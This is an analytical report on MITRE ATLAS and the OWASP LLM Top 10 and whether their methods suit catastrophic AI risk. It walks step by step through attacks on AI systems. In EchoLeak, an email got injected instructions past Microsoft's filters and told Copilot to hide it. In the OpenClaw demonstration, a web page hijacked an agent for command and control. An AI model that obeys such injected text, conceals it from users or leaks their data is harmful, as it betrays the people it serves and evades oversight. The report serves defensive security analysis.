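# MITRE ATLAS, the OWASP LLM Top 10 and whether their method suits catastrophic AI risks

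## What AI security vocabularies list and where they come from

AI security vocabularies are catalogues of terms for attacks on AI systems and for the weaknesses that let those attacks succeed. Security teams use them to label events, plan tests and compare defences. MITRE ATLAS, which the American non-profit MITRE maintains, is a matrix of the techniques attackers use against AI systems, with records of particular cases attached. Contributors to the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, write the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications, a ranked list of security risks in software built on large language models (LLMs). Both grew out of older catalogues for ordinary computer security and kept much of their design.

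### One email, four descriptions

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security showed that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software, leak a company's confidential data. The attack became known as EchoLeak. Copilot answers a question by first searching the user's emails and files and adding what it finds to the model's prompt. The model cannot reliably distinguish instructions from text it should only read, so anyone who can email the user can try to insert instructions of their own. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection.

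*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs an attack on Microsoft Copilot in which each step got past a different safeguard. Microsoft ran a classifier that looked for injected instructions, but it let the researchers' email through because they had worded it as an ordinary business request to its human reader. A filter stripped outside links from Copilot's answers but missed a less common notation that puts the address on a separate line. The victim would still have had to click the link, so the researchers had Copilot put the address into an image, which the chat window fetches automatically, with the stolen text included in the address. The chat window loaded images only from approved sites, but one of these, Microsoft Teams, offered a service that fetches any address it receives, and that service forwarded the request to its destination. The email also told Copilot not to mention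 it, "for compliance".

People who record attacks can describe this one in at least four ways. One is by its *technique*, the way an attacker reaches an immediate goal. Here the technique was planting instructions in content that an assistant will later read. That description isn't specific to Microsoft, so it stays useful after Microsoft repairs its product.

A *vulnerability* is a weakness in a system that an attack can use. EchoLeak is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public register of software flaws. According to GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), Microsoft scored its severity at 9.3 out of 10 and the US National Vulnerability Database at 7.5. The scores differ because Microsoft judged that an attacker could reach beyond the flawed component and tamper with some data, while the database's analysts judged that an attacker could do neither. The entry classes the flaw as a failure to neutralise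 special elements in text that one component passes to another. This label is slightly odd for an attack by email in plain business English, which contains no special characters to neutralise. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, a month before it became public.

An *incident* is an event in which an attack or a failure reached a real target. By this definition EchoLeak was not an incident, because Microsoft had no evidence that anyone had used the flaw against its customers. Reddy and Gujral call it the first real-world exploit of its kind, which is true only if a researchers' demonstration on a commercial product counts as "real-world". Criminals have since used the underlying idea. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security firm Barracuda had found phishing emails written to manipulate both the human recipient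 and the recipient's AI assistant.

*Harm* is the damage that people or organisations suffer, such as leaked files, and then perhaps a lost contract or a blackmail demand. EchoLeak caused no known harm. A stolen password could have led to these same harms, so a record that names only the harm gives a defender little idea what to fix.

One attack can receive several labels even within a single vocabulary. Reddy and Gujral label the steps of the email attack with five of the ten entries in the 2023 OWASP list for language models. They class the hidden instruction as Prompt Injection, Copilot's retrieval of the email as Excessive Agency (giving an AI system more access or freedom than it needs), and the outgoing link as Insecure Output Handling. They put the image with the secret in its address under Sensitive Information Disclosure, and the instruction not to mention the email under Overreliance.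 Some of these entries name something the attacker does, others name a design fault, and Sensitive Information Disclosure is closer to a harm.

### ATT&CK and the case for describing behaviour

ATLAS takes its format from ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of behaviour observed in people who break into computer networks. Strom, Applebaum and colleagues (2018), in *MITRE ATT&CK*, trace the catalogue to FMX, a research environment that MITRE set up in 2010 inside a working part of its own corporate network. One team there imitated real intruders while another tried to catch them. MITRE assumed that the intruder had already got in, and measured success by how well the defenders detected behaviour that real groups had shown. Both teams needed the same list of that behaviour, and MITRE drew up the first version in September 2013, mainly for Windows networks. It published the list in May 2015 with 96 techniques.

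ATT&CK groups its techniques under *tactics*. A tactic is the attacker's immediate goal at one stage of an attack, such as gaining access or learning the layout of a network. The level below the technique is the *sub-technique*, a narrower variant, and the level below that is the *procedure*, the particular way someone carried out the technique in a recorded case. In an example from Strom and colleagues, an intruder who wants to know how a machine connects to its network can run the Windows program ipconfig.exe or get the same details from a command in PowerShell, another Windows tool. Both are procedures for the technique System Network Configuration Discovery. A defender who watches only for ipconfig.exe will miss the PowerShell command but may believe the whole technique is covered.

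Before ATT&CK, defenders' lists mostly contained the digital fingerprints of malicious files and the internet addresses of attackers' servers. These lists quickly become outdated. Sqrrl's *A Framework for Cyber Threat Hunting Part 1* explains that attackers can easily alter a program to change its fingerprint, or switch addresses, but that their habits of working are "sticky and expensive" to change. The security analyst David Bianco drew this as a "Pyramid of Pain", with the items that are easiest to change at the bottom and behaviour at the top. *Summiting the Pyramid* (Adams, Daszczyszak and Luke, 2024), part of MITRE's later work on detection, builds on his idea: the higher up the pyramid a defender can detect an intruder, the more effort the intruder needs to evade detection.

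Behaviour is also harder to use for detection. Sqrrl concedes that most security tools are poorly suited to spotting it. Administrators run ipconfig.exe all the time, for example, so an alarm at every use would overwhelm analysts. Strom and colleagues therefore warn against treating ATT&CK as a checklist and call coverage of every technique unrealistic.

A shared list helps analysts communicate as well as detect attacks. Portland State University's *Adversary Models* explains that without one, analysts may use different terms for the same technique, such as "lateral movement" and "network pivot", and nobody can match findings across cases. The need for common terms may account for much of ATT&CK's spread. MITRE (2026) cites a 2022 survey in which more than 80% of North American organisations called ATT&CK "critical" or "very important" to their security operations, though the figure comes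 from MITRE's own publicity.

The catalogue has grown a good deal. Version 20, released on October 13, 2026, has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for company networks, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026). It also has smaller matrices for mobile devices and industrial control systems, and entries for 182 attacker groups and 61 campaigns. The new campaigns include attacks on American water utilities and an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure.

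ATT&CK is not meant to list every way of attacking software, and other vocabularies cover related subjects. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), also from MITRE, lists types of software flaw, and Microsoft classified EchoLeak under one of its entries. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a taxonomy of adversarial machine learning, AI 100-2, which sorts attacks on AI systems by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge and by the stage of the system's life at which they occur.

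### The OWASP Top 10 as a list of priorities

OWASP's older and better-known Top 10 covers web applications. Jeff Williams, one of OWASP's founders, wrote the first version in 2001. Steve Wilson, who later started the list for language models, recalls in O'Reilly's *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications* that the web was then only a few years old and most developers had little idea how to build a secure site. Williams wanted to give programmers with limited time a short list of the most serious risks, so they would know what to worry about first. ATT&CK's typical user is instead an analyst trying to work out what an intruder might be doing on the network right now.

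To cover the field with only ten categories, OWASP's *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025) defines each one broadly. The categories, from Broken Access Control at the top to Mishandling of Exceptional Conditions at the bottom, cover 248 of the 968 entries in CWE, and Broken Access Control alone covers 40. OWASP admits that ten categories without some overlap are "basically impossible". It chose eight of them from test results on more than 2.8 million applications and two from a survey of practitioners, reasoning that test results lag behind because years can pass between the discovery of a weakness and a reliable way of testing for it at scale.

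The broader categories have changed what the list is useful for. According to NVISO's *OWASP Top 10 2025* (2026), the Top 10 began as a set of vulnerabilities needing immediate repair, and its categories have grown broader and vaguer ever since. NVISO, a security firm that tests systems for clients, advises against ordering a test "according to the Top 10". OWASP agrees to the extent that it now presents the list as an awareness document and refers people who want a testable standard to another of its publications.

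### From ATT&CK to ATLAS, and from web applications to language models

In October 2020 Microsoft and MITRE, with 11 other organisations, released the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, the direct ancestor of ATLAS. Microsoft had surveyed 28 businesses and found that 25 lacked the right tools to secure their machine learning systems. Microsoft's *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020) explains that the matrix copies ATT&CK's layout because security analysts already knew it. The matrix contains attacks that Microsoft and MITRE had vetted as effective against systems in use. It lists phishing alongside attacks on the model itself because its creators had noticed that attackers combine old methods with new ones.

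Mikel Rodriguez, who directed MITRE's work on AI, defended the reliance on real events in an interview with MITRE. He said that anyone who tries to imagine the whole universe of possible threats will "never get anywhere". The original aims were modest. In the same interview, his colleague Charles Clancy said people often overstated the risks of AI, and repeated a power industry joke that the electric grid's most dangerous adversaries are squirrels. Rodriguez expected "plenty of big problems ahead" that the matrix would not address.

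The matrix was renamed ATLAS, short for Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems, in spring 2021 (Eidson, *MITRE ATLAS Takes on AI System Theft*). MITRE (2021) opened the public website that June with 16 tactics, 30 techniques, 17 sub-techniques and 13 case studies. Fourteen of the tactics, which describe attackers' goals, came from ATT&CK, so most of what was new was in the techniques and case studies. ATLAS has since expanded quickly. MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026) describes monthly releases and more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques from a single project, many of them about AI agents.

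The borrowed layout hides a difference between ordinary software flaws and weaknesses in machine learning. An ordinary flaw belongs to a particular piece of software, and its maker can fix it. Attacks on machine learning exploit limitations of the algorithms themselves, according to MITRE's *Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems*. EchoLeak involved both kinds of weakness. Microsoft could fix the link filter, but models that follow instructions in the text they read are still widely used.

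The OWASP list for language models began less formally in spring 2023, when Wilson collected research papers on the security of language models, had ChatGPT summarise them, showed it a few entries from the web list and asked for a draft in the same format. He sent the result to Williams without mentioning that ChatGPT had written most of it, and Williams encouraged him to go on. Experts then revised the draft heavily. OWASP (2023) reported that by version 0.5, five weeks after the project was announced, more than 370 people had joined and about half of the original entries had been removed. Version 1.0 came out at the start of August 2023.

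The third edition of the OWASP LLM Top 10 appeared on August 4, 2026. Prompt injection still ranks first, although Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports relatively few recorded incidents of it. For this edition, the project compared its experts' judgement with thousands of recorded incidents, according to OWASP (2026), and added more cross-references to ATLAS and CWE.

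### Vocabularies for catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk here means a possible event that would kill very many people or do comparable damage to society. People who assess such risks from AI use *threat models*, which describe who or what could cause harm, by what steps, to what target and with what result. Two common kinds are *misuse*, in which people use an AI system to do harm, for instance to help make a biological weapon, and *loss of control*, in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system.

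Assessors of these risks have the same naming problem as the analysts who wrote of pivots and lateral movements. Suppose two companies each announce that their safeguards prevent the misuse of a model for biological weapons. One may have blocked questions about obtaining a pathogen and the other questions about spreading it, but an outsider who sees only the announcements cannot tell. Shared names for the steps would reveal the gap and let a government see which steps nobody had tested. This has already begun for cyberattacks. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) uses ATT&CK's tactics and techniques to classify a year of investigations into the malicious use of AI. MITRE encourages others to build similar catalogues, and Strom and colleagues wrote their account of ATT&CK partly as a guide to doing so in other fields.

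ATT&CK gained its credibility by admitting only techniques that attackers have been seen using. That rule is hard to apply to AI catastrophes, because there are none on record and the purpose of assessing them is to prevent them. A catalogue could draw on failed attempts, laboratory tests and the early steps of attacks, which do leave records, but its builders would have to hope that the missing last steps resemble the recorded ones. If they included imagined steps instead, they would face Rodriguez's objection. Loss of control is also hard to fit into ATT&CK, because its columns are the goals of an outside attacker, and an AI system that escapes human control may have no attacker behind it. ATLAS's entries are fine-grained and closely linked to cases. Whether such entries can describe these events, or only the conventional threats MITRE designed them for, depends first on how ATLAS builds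 an entry.

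## How the ATLAS matrix is organised

MITRE distributes ATLAS as a single structured text file alongside the public website. The July 2026 release, MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), contains 16 tactics, 101 techniques, 77 sub-techniques and 37 mitigations (recommended defences). The tactics are attackers' goals and form the columns of the matrix, and each technique appears in the column for every goal it serves. Evade AI Model, for example, means giving a model an input that produces a wrong answer. MITRE lists it under Initial Access when fraudsters use it to pass a face check, under Defense Evasion when attackers use it to get malicious traffic past a detector, and under Impact when the wrong answer is itself the damage.

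### The 16 tactics

The columns roughly follow the order of an attack. In Reconnaissance, the attacker finds out how the target uses AI, for instance by reading research its staff have published. In Resource Development, the attacker gathers what the attack needs, such as rented computers, fake accounts or public copies of the models the target relies on. In Initial Access, the attacker first gets into the target's systems, perhaps with a stolen password or through a tampered software package that the target installs.

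AI Model Access comes next and has no counterpart in ATT&CK. It covers every way of reaching the model, including holding a full copy, querying it through a paid service, and changing the scene in front of a camera whose pictures the model interprets. Much of this access is legal. Someone breaking into a company network must first get past its defences, but an ordinary customer of an AI service already has all the access that many attacks on its model require.

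The next eight columns come from ATT&CK. Execution means running the attacker's code, which can happen when someone loads a model file with a program hidden inside it. Persistence means keeping a foothold through restarts and password changes. Poisoned training data is one way to do this, since a model can keep the behaviour it learned after the data is deleted. Privilege Escalation means gaining higher permissions. In ATLAS this includes jailbreaking an assistant (getting it to ignore its safety rules) so that it will operate tools for the attacker. Defense Evasion is hiding from security software, and Credential Access is stealing passwords and keys. Discovery is looking around inside the system, Lateral Movement is going from one machine or service to another, and Collection is gathering whatever is worth stealing.

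AI Attack Staging is the other column specific to AI. It covers how an attacker tailors an attack to a particular model, typically by training a substitute model, finding inputs that fool it, and checking that they also fool the target. Much of this can happen on the attacker's own computers, where the target cannot observe it, and MITRE acknowledges that such steps are difficult to mitigate.

Three columns remain. Command and Control means sending orders to systems the attacker has already compromised, and some newer techniques hide those orders in normal traffic to an AI service. Exfiltration means getting stolen data out, and one of its techniques, LLM Response Rendering, matches the image trick at the end of EchoLeak. Impact is the damage the attacker does at the end.

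Fourteen of the 16 tactics reference the matching tactic in ATT&CK. ATLAS has included Command and Control since April 2024 and Lateral Movement since October 2025, so older descriptions may show a smaller matrix. Of the 101 techniques, 28 also have an ATT&CK reference, and a few more, such as Reverse Shell, are ordinary intrusion methods without one. In April 2026 MITRE split ATT&CK's Defense Evasion into two tactics, Stealth and Defense Impairment. ATLAS still had the single tactic three months later, so a team that uses both catalogues has to reconcile them by hand.

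### The fields of one entry

Each ATLAS entry has a name and an identifier. LLM Prompt Injection, the technique behind EchoLeak, has the identifier AML.T0051. The identifier is more stable than the name, because MITRE sometimes renames entries. The technique now called AI Agent Tool Invocation was LLM Plugin Compromise until September 2025.

The description explains in a few paragraphs how an attacker writes input that makes a language model act in unintended ways, often by getting it to ignore its original instructions. This can give the attacker a foothold for further steps, a way around the model's defences, or the ability to issue commands that only a trusted user should give. The description names no product, so it applies to any system with the same weakness.

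Prompt injection has three sub-techniques, each with its own number, such as AML.T0051.001 for Indirect injection. In Direct injection, the attacker types the instructions as a user of the model. In Indirect injection, the model takes them in from another source, such as a web page or the EchoLeak email. In Triggered injection, the instructions stay inactive until a user does something or an event occurs in the victim's system.

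The platform field lists the kinds of system a technique applies to. MITRE uses four: Predictive AI (models that classify or score things), Generative AI, Agentic AI (models that can use software tools and carry out tasks over many steps) and Enterprise (ordinary company computing). Prompt injection applies to generative and agentic systems, but its Triggered variant applies only to agentic ones.

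The entry has no ATT&CK reference because ATT&CK has no equivalent entry. The neighbouring entry, Phishing, has one because phishing is an old method of deceiving people. An email like EchoLeak's arrives by the same route but manipulates the software instead. The remaining fields record that the entry was created in October 2023 and last changed in May 2026, and give a maturity level, which grades the evidence behind the technique.

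MITRE lists mitigations separately from techniques and links the two. Each mitigation has a category (policy, AI engineering or conventional security) and a list of the stages in a system's life when it applies. At least four mitigations deal with injected instructions. Generative AI Guardrails are filters that screen prompts, retrieved documents and answers. Generative AI Guidelines are standing instructions to the model, for example to treat outside content as untrusted. A third mitigation limits the tools an agent may use once untrusted text has entered its prompt, and a fourth cleans the data that passes between an agent and its tools.

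A filter has to recognise the injection, which Microsoft's classifier failed to do with EchoLeak. Limiting an agent's tools reduces the damage even when nobody notices the injection. The mitigation entries have no field for how well a defence works, so readers have to compare the defences themselves.

The file also contains small errors. The entry on using stolen session cookies, the tokens that keep a user logged in, cites AML.T0103 for the theft, but that number belongs to Deploy AI Agent. The correct number is AML.T0113. Two techniques for exploiting software flaws, one to obtain passwords and one to evade defences, share an ATT&CK number. A program that follows the links automatically will not catch these errors, though a human reader probably will.

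### How narrow an entry should be

MITRE's design rules for ATT&CK (2020) define a sub-technique only as a more specific means of reaching a goal than the technique above it. This definition does not set how specific a sub-technique should be, since anyone can always describe a method more specifically.

MITRE's reasons for having sub-techniques are more helpful. It says they allow a fuller description of how a behaviour looks on a particular platform and make it easier to add new kinds of technology whose techniques overlap with existing ones. So a variant deserves its own entry when defenders would have to look somewhere else to see it. Direct and indirect prompt injection pass this test because defenders would find the first in what users type and the second in the documents and web pages the model reads.

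A technique need not have sub-techniques, and a sub-technique need not serve every tactic that its parent serves. MITRE's example is Process Injection, which means running code inside another program. Process Injection serves more than one tactic, but one of its sub-techniques may be useful only for Defense Evasion.

Entries that are too broad let companies overestimate their protection. If prompt injection were a single entry, a company that filtered its users' messages could mark it as covered without guarding against injections in email. The same problem occurs one level down in ATT&CK's ipconfig.exe example.

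When entries are too narrow, they multiply until analysts can no longer navigate them. *MITRE ATT&CK July 2020 Update* (2020), by the security company Tripwire, put the number of techniques for company networks at 266 and growing when MITRE introduced sub-techniques. An earlier Tripwire article had discussed the problem of ATT&CK becoming "too big and cumbersome" and criticised its ad hoc structure. The total number of entries has grown a great deal since 2020, but the top level, which most people read first, has shrunk to 227 techniques.

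Narrow entries also go out of date. The ATLAS entry for LLM Jailbreak has no sub-techniques, but its description lists nine common strategies, including role play, fictional framing and requests that start harmlessly and escalate. Separate entries for these would need constant revision, because model developers keep patching against them and attackers keep inventing new ones. Analysts would also have to decide whether a request to act out a scene in a novel is role play or fiction, when the answer hardly affects the defence.

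ATLAS is not always this sparing with its distinctions. Search Open Technical Databases, a reconnaissance technique, has three sub-techniques, for journals, preprint repositories and technical blogs. A company has little reason to care which of these an attacker read. ATLAS also has three top-level techniques for obtaining passwords through an AI agent, one each for passwords in the agent's settings, in the documents it searches and in a connected tool. These look more like variants of one technique. SC Media has made the same complaint about ATT&CK, that the level of detail varies across the matrix.

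For some borderline cases, MITRE explains in a technique's entry how to distinguish it from similar techniques. For example, an AI agent may pick up hidden instructions while using one of its tools. If the attacker planted them in a data source that the tool consults, the technique is AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning. If they came straight from the attacker's own website, it may be Drive-by Compromise. If the tool itself is malicious and altered its result, the technique is AI Agent Tool Poisoning: Runtime Response. If the attacker introduced them through one of the victim's public applications, such as a help desk form, Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application may also apply.

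The text that reaches the model could be identical in all of these cases. The labels depend on who controls the source, and that determines whether the remedy is to clean the database, block the website or remove the tool. This distinction is sensible, but an investigator has to know where the text came from to apply it, and a victim who has only a record of the agent's strange behaviour may not know.

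ATLAS is flatter than ATT&CK. Only 25 of its 101 techniques have sub-techniques, whereas ATT&CK averages more than two sub-techniques per technique. MITRE is still reorganising ATLAS. In July 2026 it created Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts, with separate sub-techniques for datasets, models and agent tools. The agent tools sub-technique had been a separate entry since February, according to *MITRE Corporation*, a third-party summary. Technique numbers run from 0 to 115, but 15 are now vacant. Any count of ATLAS entries therefore depends partly on how MITRE has divided them.

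### Growth and the entries for AI agents

Even with that caution, the growth since launch is striking. The first row below comes from release notes by MITRE (2022), the second from MITRE's notes for version 5.0.0 and the last from a count of the July 2026 file. The July 2022 counts are the same as those at launch.

| Release | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Mitigations | Case studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
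| July 2022 (version 2.0.1) | 16 | 30 | 17 | none listed | 13 |
| September 2025 (version 5.0.0) | 15 | 66 | 46 | 26 | 33 |
| July 2026 (version 2026.07) | 16 | 101 | 77 | 37 | up to 68 |

The last figure is a maximum because the case studies are numbered from 0 to 67 and MITRE may have withdrawn some. MITRE added 35 techniques in the ten months after September 2025, almost as many as in the previous three years or so. The number of tactics fell and then recovered. Several of the ATT&CK tactics in the July 2022 release appear to have been removed and later restored, judging by the dates for Command and Control and Lateral Movement.

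The list has grown recently partly because companies began to give language models access to their email, files and software, which gave attackers new ways in. It has also grown because more effort has gone into collecting entries. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, thank 16 organisations for their contributions, including five banks, Microsoft and the security firm CrowdStrike, and describe a new submission process that makes it easier for outsiders to propose entries. The length of the list is therefore a poor guide to how fast attacks are increasing.

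Many of the new entries began at Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents. Its researchers had already compiled an open-source catalogue, the AI Agents Attack Matrix. Zenity and MITRE adapted material from it into seven new ATLAS techniques and seven new sub-techniques, which MITRE released in September 2025.

These entries correspond to parts that an agent can have and a simple chatbot lacks. AI Agent Context Poisoning covers planting instructions in an agent's memory, where they can affect later conversations, or in a long chat thread that several people share. An attacker can also change every agent that shares a configuration file by modifying that file. The configuration may contain passwords for other services. To find out what an agent can do, an attacker can read its configuration or ask it which tools it has.

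The remaining entries cover theft. In Data from AI Services, an attacker uses a company's own assistant to collect its documents, including ones the attacker could not open directly. In Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation, the attacker gets the agent to send the data out, for example in an email. In these attacks the attacker uses software that the victim installed on purpose and gave broad permissions, so a search for malicious programs may find nothing.

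MITRE has kept adding to this group. By July 2026 the file had 27 techniques and sub-techniques that apply only to agents, all but one dating from September 2025 or later. They include AI Agent Clickbait, which lures an agent into pressing a button or copying a harmful command, and Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation. In Deploy AI Agent, the intruder launches an agent inside the victim's systems and lets it decide how to reach a goal. MITRE notes that this means a "loss of control for the adversary". The phrase has a much narrower meaning here than in discussions of catastrophic risk, because it refers to the attacker losing control.

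Where these entries come from probably affects which threats receive attention. Firms that run assistants over their own data, and firms that sell protection for such assistants, have good reason to document theft, fraud and sabotage, because they see these things and their customers pay to prevent them. Outsiders can propose techniques for graver threats, but most contributing organisations have more immediate concerns.

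### External Harms

Damage beyond the attacked system has its own technique under Impact, called External Harms (AML.T0048). It applies when attackers abuse their access to a system to hurt the organisation that runs it, its users or the general public. It has five sub-techniques:

- Financial Harm is the loss of money or property through theft, fraud or pressure to pay.
- Reputational Harm is a loss of public trust in an organisation.
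- Societal Harm reaches the general public or a vulnerable group. MITRE's example is children seeing vulgar content.
- User Harm falls on individual victims and may itself be financial or reputational.
- AI Intellectual Property Theft is the theft of a model, its training data or similar material.

The categories overlap because some describe the type of damage and others describe who suffers it. A scam that empties a customer's bank account is both Financial Harm and User Harm.

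None of them has a field for the size of the harm. MITRE applies Financial Harm to a case in which two people in China fooled a tax office's face recognition system and fraudulently collected $77 million, but the same label would apply to a much smaller fraud. The maturity level grades only the evidence that someone has used a technique. Societal Harm already has the highest level, Realized, which a single real incident of modest size would justify.

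MITRE has a reasonable case for leaving severity out, because the consequences of a technique depend on the system it is used against. A prompt injection may be a nuisance in a shopping chatbot and dangerous in an assistant that can alter hospital records. In its testing guidance, MITRE asks teams to rank possible attacks by likelihood and severity for the system they are examining. Severity scores for software flaws are easier to assign because each flaw belongs to a known product, but Microsoft and the National Vulnerability Database still disagreed about EchoLeak's score.

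This argument is much weaker for an entry that describes the harm itself. An epidemic that killed a million people would differ from a vulgar chatbot reply whatever system the attacker had used, yet Societal Harm is the closest label in ATLAS for both. In a case study of Chinese companies that trained their models on the outputs of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, MITRE warns that the resulting models lack safeguards against uses such as bioweapon development. But none of the 178 techniques and sub-techniques in ATLAS describes that use.

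A severity scale would be easy to add and would at least separate an epidemic from a vulgar reply, but it would not show how an attacker got from a model's answer to a mass killing. The steps in between would include obtaining materials, producing a weapon and releasing it, and most of them take place outside any computer system. ATLAS has three sub-techniques for the kinds of publication an attacker might read before an attack, but only one for all the harm the public might suffer afterwards.

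## How ATLAS ties techniques to cases and grades the evidence

MITRE backs its techniques with case studies, step-by-step records of attacks on AI systems. Some attacks were crimes and others were tests by security researchers. MITRE often adds a technique after studying a case, and since September 2025 it has graded every technique by the evidence that somebody has used it.

### What a case study contains

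Each case study gives a date, a target and an actor (the person or group that carried out the attack). MITRE labels the case an *incident* if a real attacker was responsible, or an *exercise* if researchers or testers staged the attack. The main part is the procedure, an ordered list of steps, each with a tactic, a technique and a short account of what the actor did.

Since October 2021 the website has also shown these steps on the pages of the techniques they illustrate, according to MITRE (2021). Someone who doubts that attackers use a technique can go from its entry to a case, and from the case to the reports behind it. Because the steps are in order, a defender can look for the earliest point where the attack could have been stopped, and testers can replay the sequence against their own systems. MITRE has begun to supply material for such tests. Cunningham and Dotter describe playbooks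 for imitating attacks on AI systems, starting with prompt injection against company chatbots.

### ShadowRay, a real incident

Ray is an open-source program that spreads AI work over many computers. Users send it work through an interface that did not check whether they had permission. According to *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (Colter, Bendelac and colleagues, 2024), security scans did not include this problem because people disagreed about whether it was a vulnerability or a feature. Over seven months, unknown attackers sent their own jobs to other people's Ray clusters (groups of linked computers), stole sensitive information and used the machines to mine cryptocurrency. Colter and colleagues report an estimate of almost $1 billion for the hijacked machines and computing time.

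In ATLAS terms, the main steps look like this:

| What the attackers did | Tactic | Technique |
|---|---|---|
| Got in through the unprotected interface | Initial Access | Exploit Public-Facing Application |
| Gathered sensitive data from the clusters | Collection | Data from Local System |
| Sent the data out | Exfiltration | Exfiltration via Cyber Means |
| Mined cryptocurrency at the owners' expense | Impact | External Harms: Financial Harm |

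They must have found the exposed clusters first, probably by scanning the internet, which ATLAS calls Active Scanning.

Choosing the labels takes some judgement. Cost Harvesting doesn't fit the last row, even though the owners ended up with the bill. MITRE reserves that technique for attackers who set out to run up a victim's costs, and distinguishes it from hijacking a machine for one's own use. The labels also show that no step required the attackers to know anything about machine learning. They attacked AI infrastructure through an ordinary security hole.

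The case is a good argument for describing techniques as well as listing vulnerabilities. While the flaw was in dispute, a company that checked only for recognised flaws would have missed it. The technique Exploit Public-Facing Application covers it whether it is a bug or a design weakness, because MITRE's description includes both.

### An exercise against OpenClaw

OpenClaw is an open-source AI agent that carries out tasks on its user's computer and accounts without constant supervision. On February 3, 2026, researchers at the security firm HiddenLayer showed that a web page could take it over. They hid instructions in the page, disguised as OpenClaw's own control signals, and the model ran a script in response. The script added instructions to the standing text the model would receive in future, so the researchers could keep sending it commands from a remote server.

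This sequence starts with Drive-by Compromise (the web page) and continues with indirect prompt injection, AI Agent Tool Invocation and Modify AI Agent Configuration. It ends in Command and Control, with the agent relaying the attacker's orders. Almost every step depends on how language models work, unlike the steps in ShadowRay.

HiddenLayer's researchers could describe each step accurately because they had carried it out themselves, but their test does not show whether a criminal would bother to do the same. In the ShadowRay case the motive is plain, but nobody knows who the attackers were, and anyone describing their steps has to rely on the traces they left.

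Readers can easily mistake an exercise for a criminal attack. *OpenClaw Command & Control via Prompt Injection*, a diagram file for the HiddenLayer case, lists HiddenLayer as the actor and February 3 as the "Incident Date". EC-Council, which certifies security professionals, counts 57 case studies in *What Is MITRE ATLAS?* (2026) and describes them all as real-world.

### The three maturity levels

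MITRE calls its grades maturity levels. *Feasible* means a technique has worked in a research or academic setting. *Demonstrated* means it has worked on a realistic AI system, in a demonstration or a red team exercise, where testers play the attacker. *Realized* means a real attacker has used it in an incident aimed at an AI system.

The levels do not measure how dangerous or difficult a technique is. MITRE grades searching preprint sites for a target's research as Demonstrated but searching journals only as Feasible, even though any criminal can read a journal. The lower grade presumably means that no recorded case includes a journal search.

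The table below counts the 143 techniques and sub-techniques numbered up to AML.T0090 in the July 2026 file. It leaves out the 35 entries with higher numbers, most of which are newer. The rows use the platform field, where "Enterprise" means ordinary company computing.

| Applies to | Realized | Demonstrated | Feasible | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise only | 20 | 14 | 4 | 38 |
| AI agents only | 3 | 11 | 1 | 15 |
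| Other AI systems, or several kinds | 34 | 46 | 10 | 90 |
| All | 57 | 71 | 15 | 143 |

MITRE grades 40% of these entries as realized, meaning that real attackers have used them. The evidence for the other 60% comes from researchers and testers. The realized share is highest among the Enterprise entries, which include old methods such as phishing and the use of stolen accounts, and lowest among the entries for agents, which MITRE has been adding most quickly. All three realized agent entries concern tools that an agent uses, and all three could come from a single case cited by MITRE, in which attackers distributed a poisoned email tool and used it to steal users' private data.

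The number of realized entries also doesn't reliably show how many real attacks there were, because one incident can raise the grade of every technique in its sequence. ShadowRay alone supports at least four entries. The grades are still the more convenient measure of how much of ATLAS rests on real attacks, because MITRE's release notes give the total number of case studies without separating incidents from exercises.

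Some of the grades are hard to defend:

- MITRE grades Deepfake-Assisted Phishing as Feasible, yet the same entry cites a string of real frauds, including one that reportedly cost the engineering firm Arup $25 million. One possible reason is that a deepfake call fools a person and not an AI system. But ordinary phishing also fools people, and MITRE grades that as Realized.
- Extract LLM System Prompt is Feasible, while a sub-technique for discovering the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model) is Demonstrated. The two entries describe almost the same act.
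- Indirect prompt injection, the technique behind EchoLeak, is only Demonstrated, although the security firm Barracuda has found criminals' phishing emails written to manipulate AI assistants.

In each case the grade is lower than the evidence seems to justify, so the true share of realized techniques is probably somewhat above 40%.

### How evidence reaches MITRE

Outsiders can submit case studies as well as techniques. The September 2025 release, for example, included a case study from a user.

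Many victims don't want to publish what happened to them, so in October 2024 MITRE launched a more private alternative, AI Incident Sharing. Anyone can report an attack or accident involving an AI system (MITRE, 2024). Members of a trusted group receive the data with identifying details removed, and MITRE considers the reporting organisation for membership. MITRE modelled the scheme on one it already runs for sharing aviation safety data. Colter and colleagues wanted reports to cover the AI components and users affected, the attacker, and how the victim detected the attack. They based the format on an existing standard for exchanging threat data so security teams could load the reports into tools they already had.

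Anonymity makes victims more willing to report, but it weakens one of the main advantages of ATLAS, because the public can't check a case that only trusted members may read. Accidents, such as an AI system wrecking a database, belong in incident sharing, but they have no obvious place in a matrix whose columns are an attacker's goals.

MITRE has also tried to work faster. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2025), the MITRE centre that runs the Secure AI project behind much of this work, planned to add findings from real-world observations to ATLAS as structured updates and to speed up incident sharing. Updates had been slow. Colter and colleagues announced four new techniques in September 2024, including one for registering a web address or software package that a chatbot has invented, but the ATLAS file lists March 2025 as the creation date for all four. MITRE has since moved to monthly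 releases, and in February 2026 it tried a quicker format, the rapid report.

### The OpenClaw investigation

The first rapid report came out on February 9, 2026, six days after HiddenLayer's demonstration. In it, MITRE (2026) examined four cases from a period of ten days:

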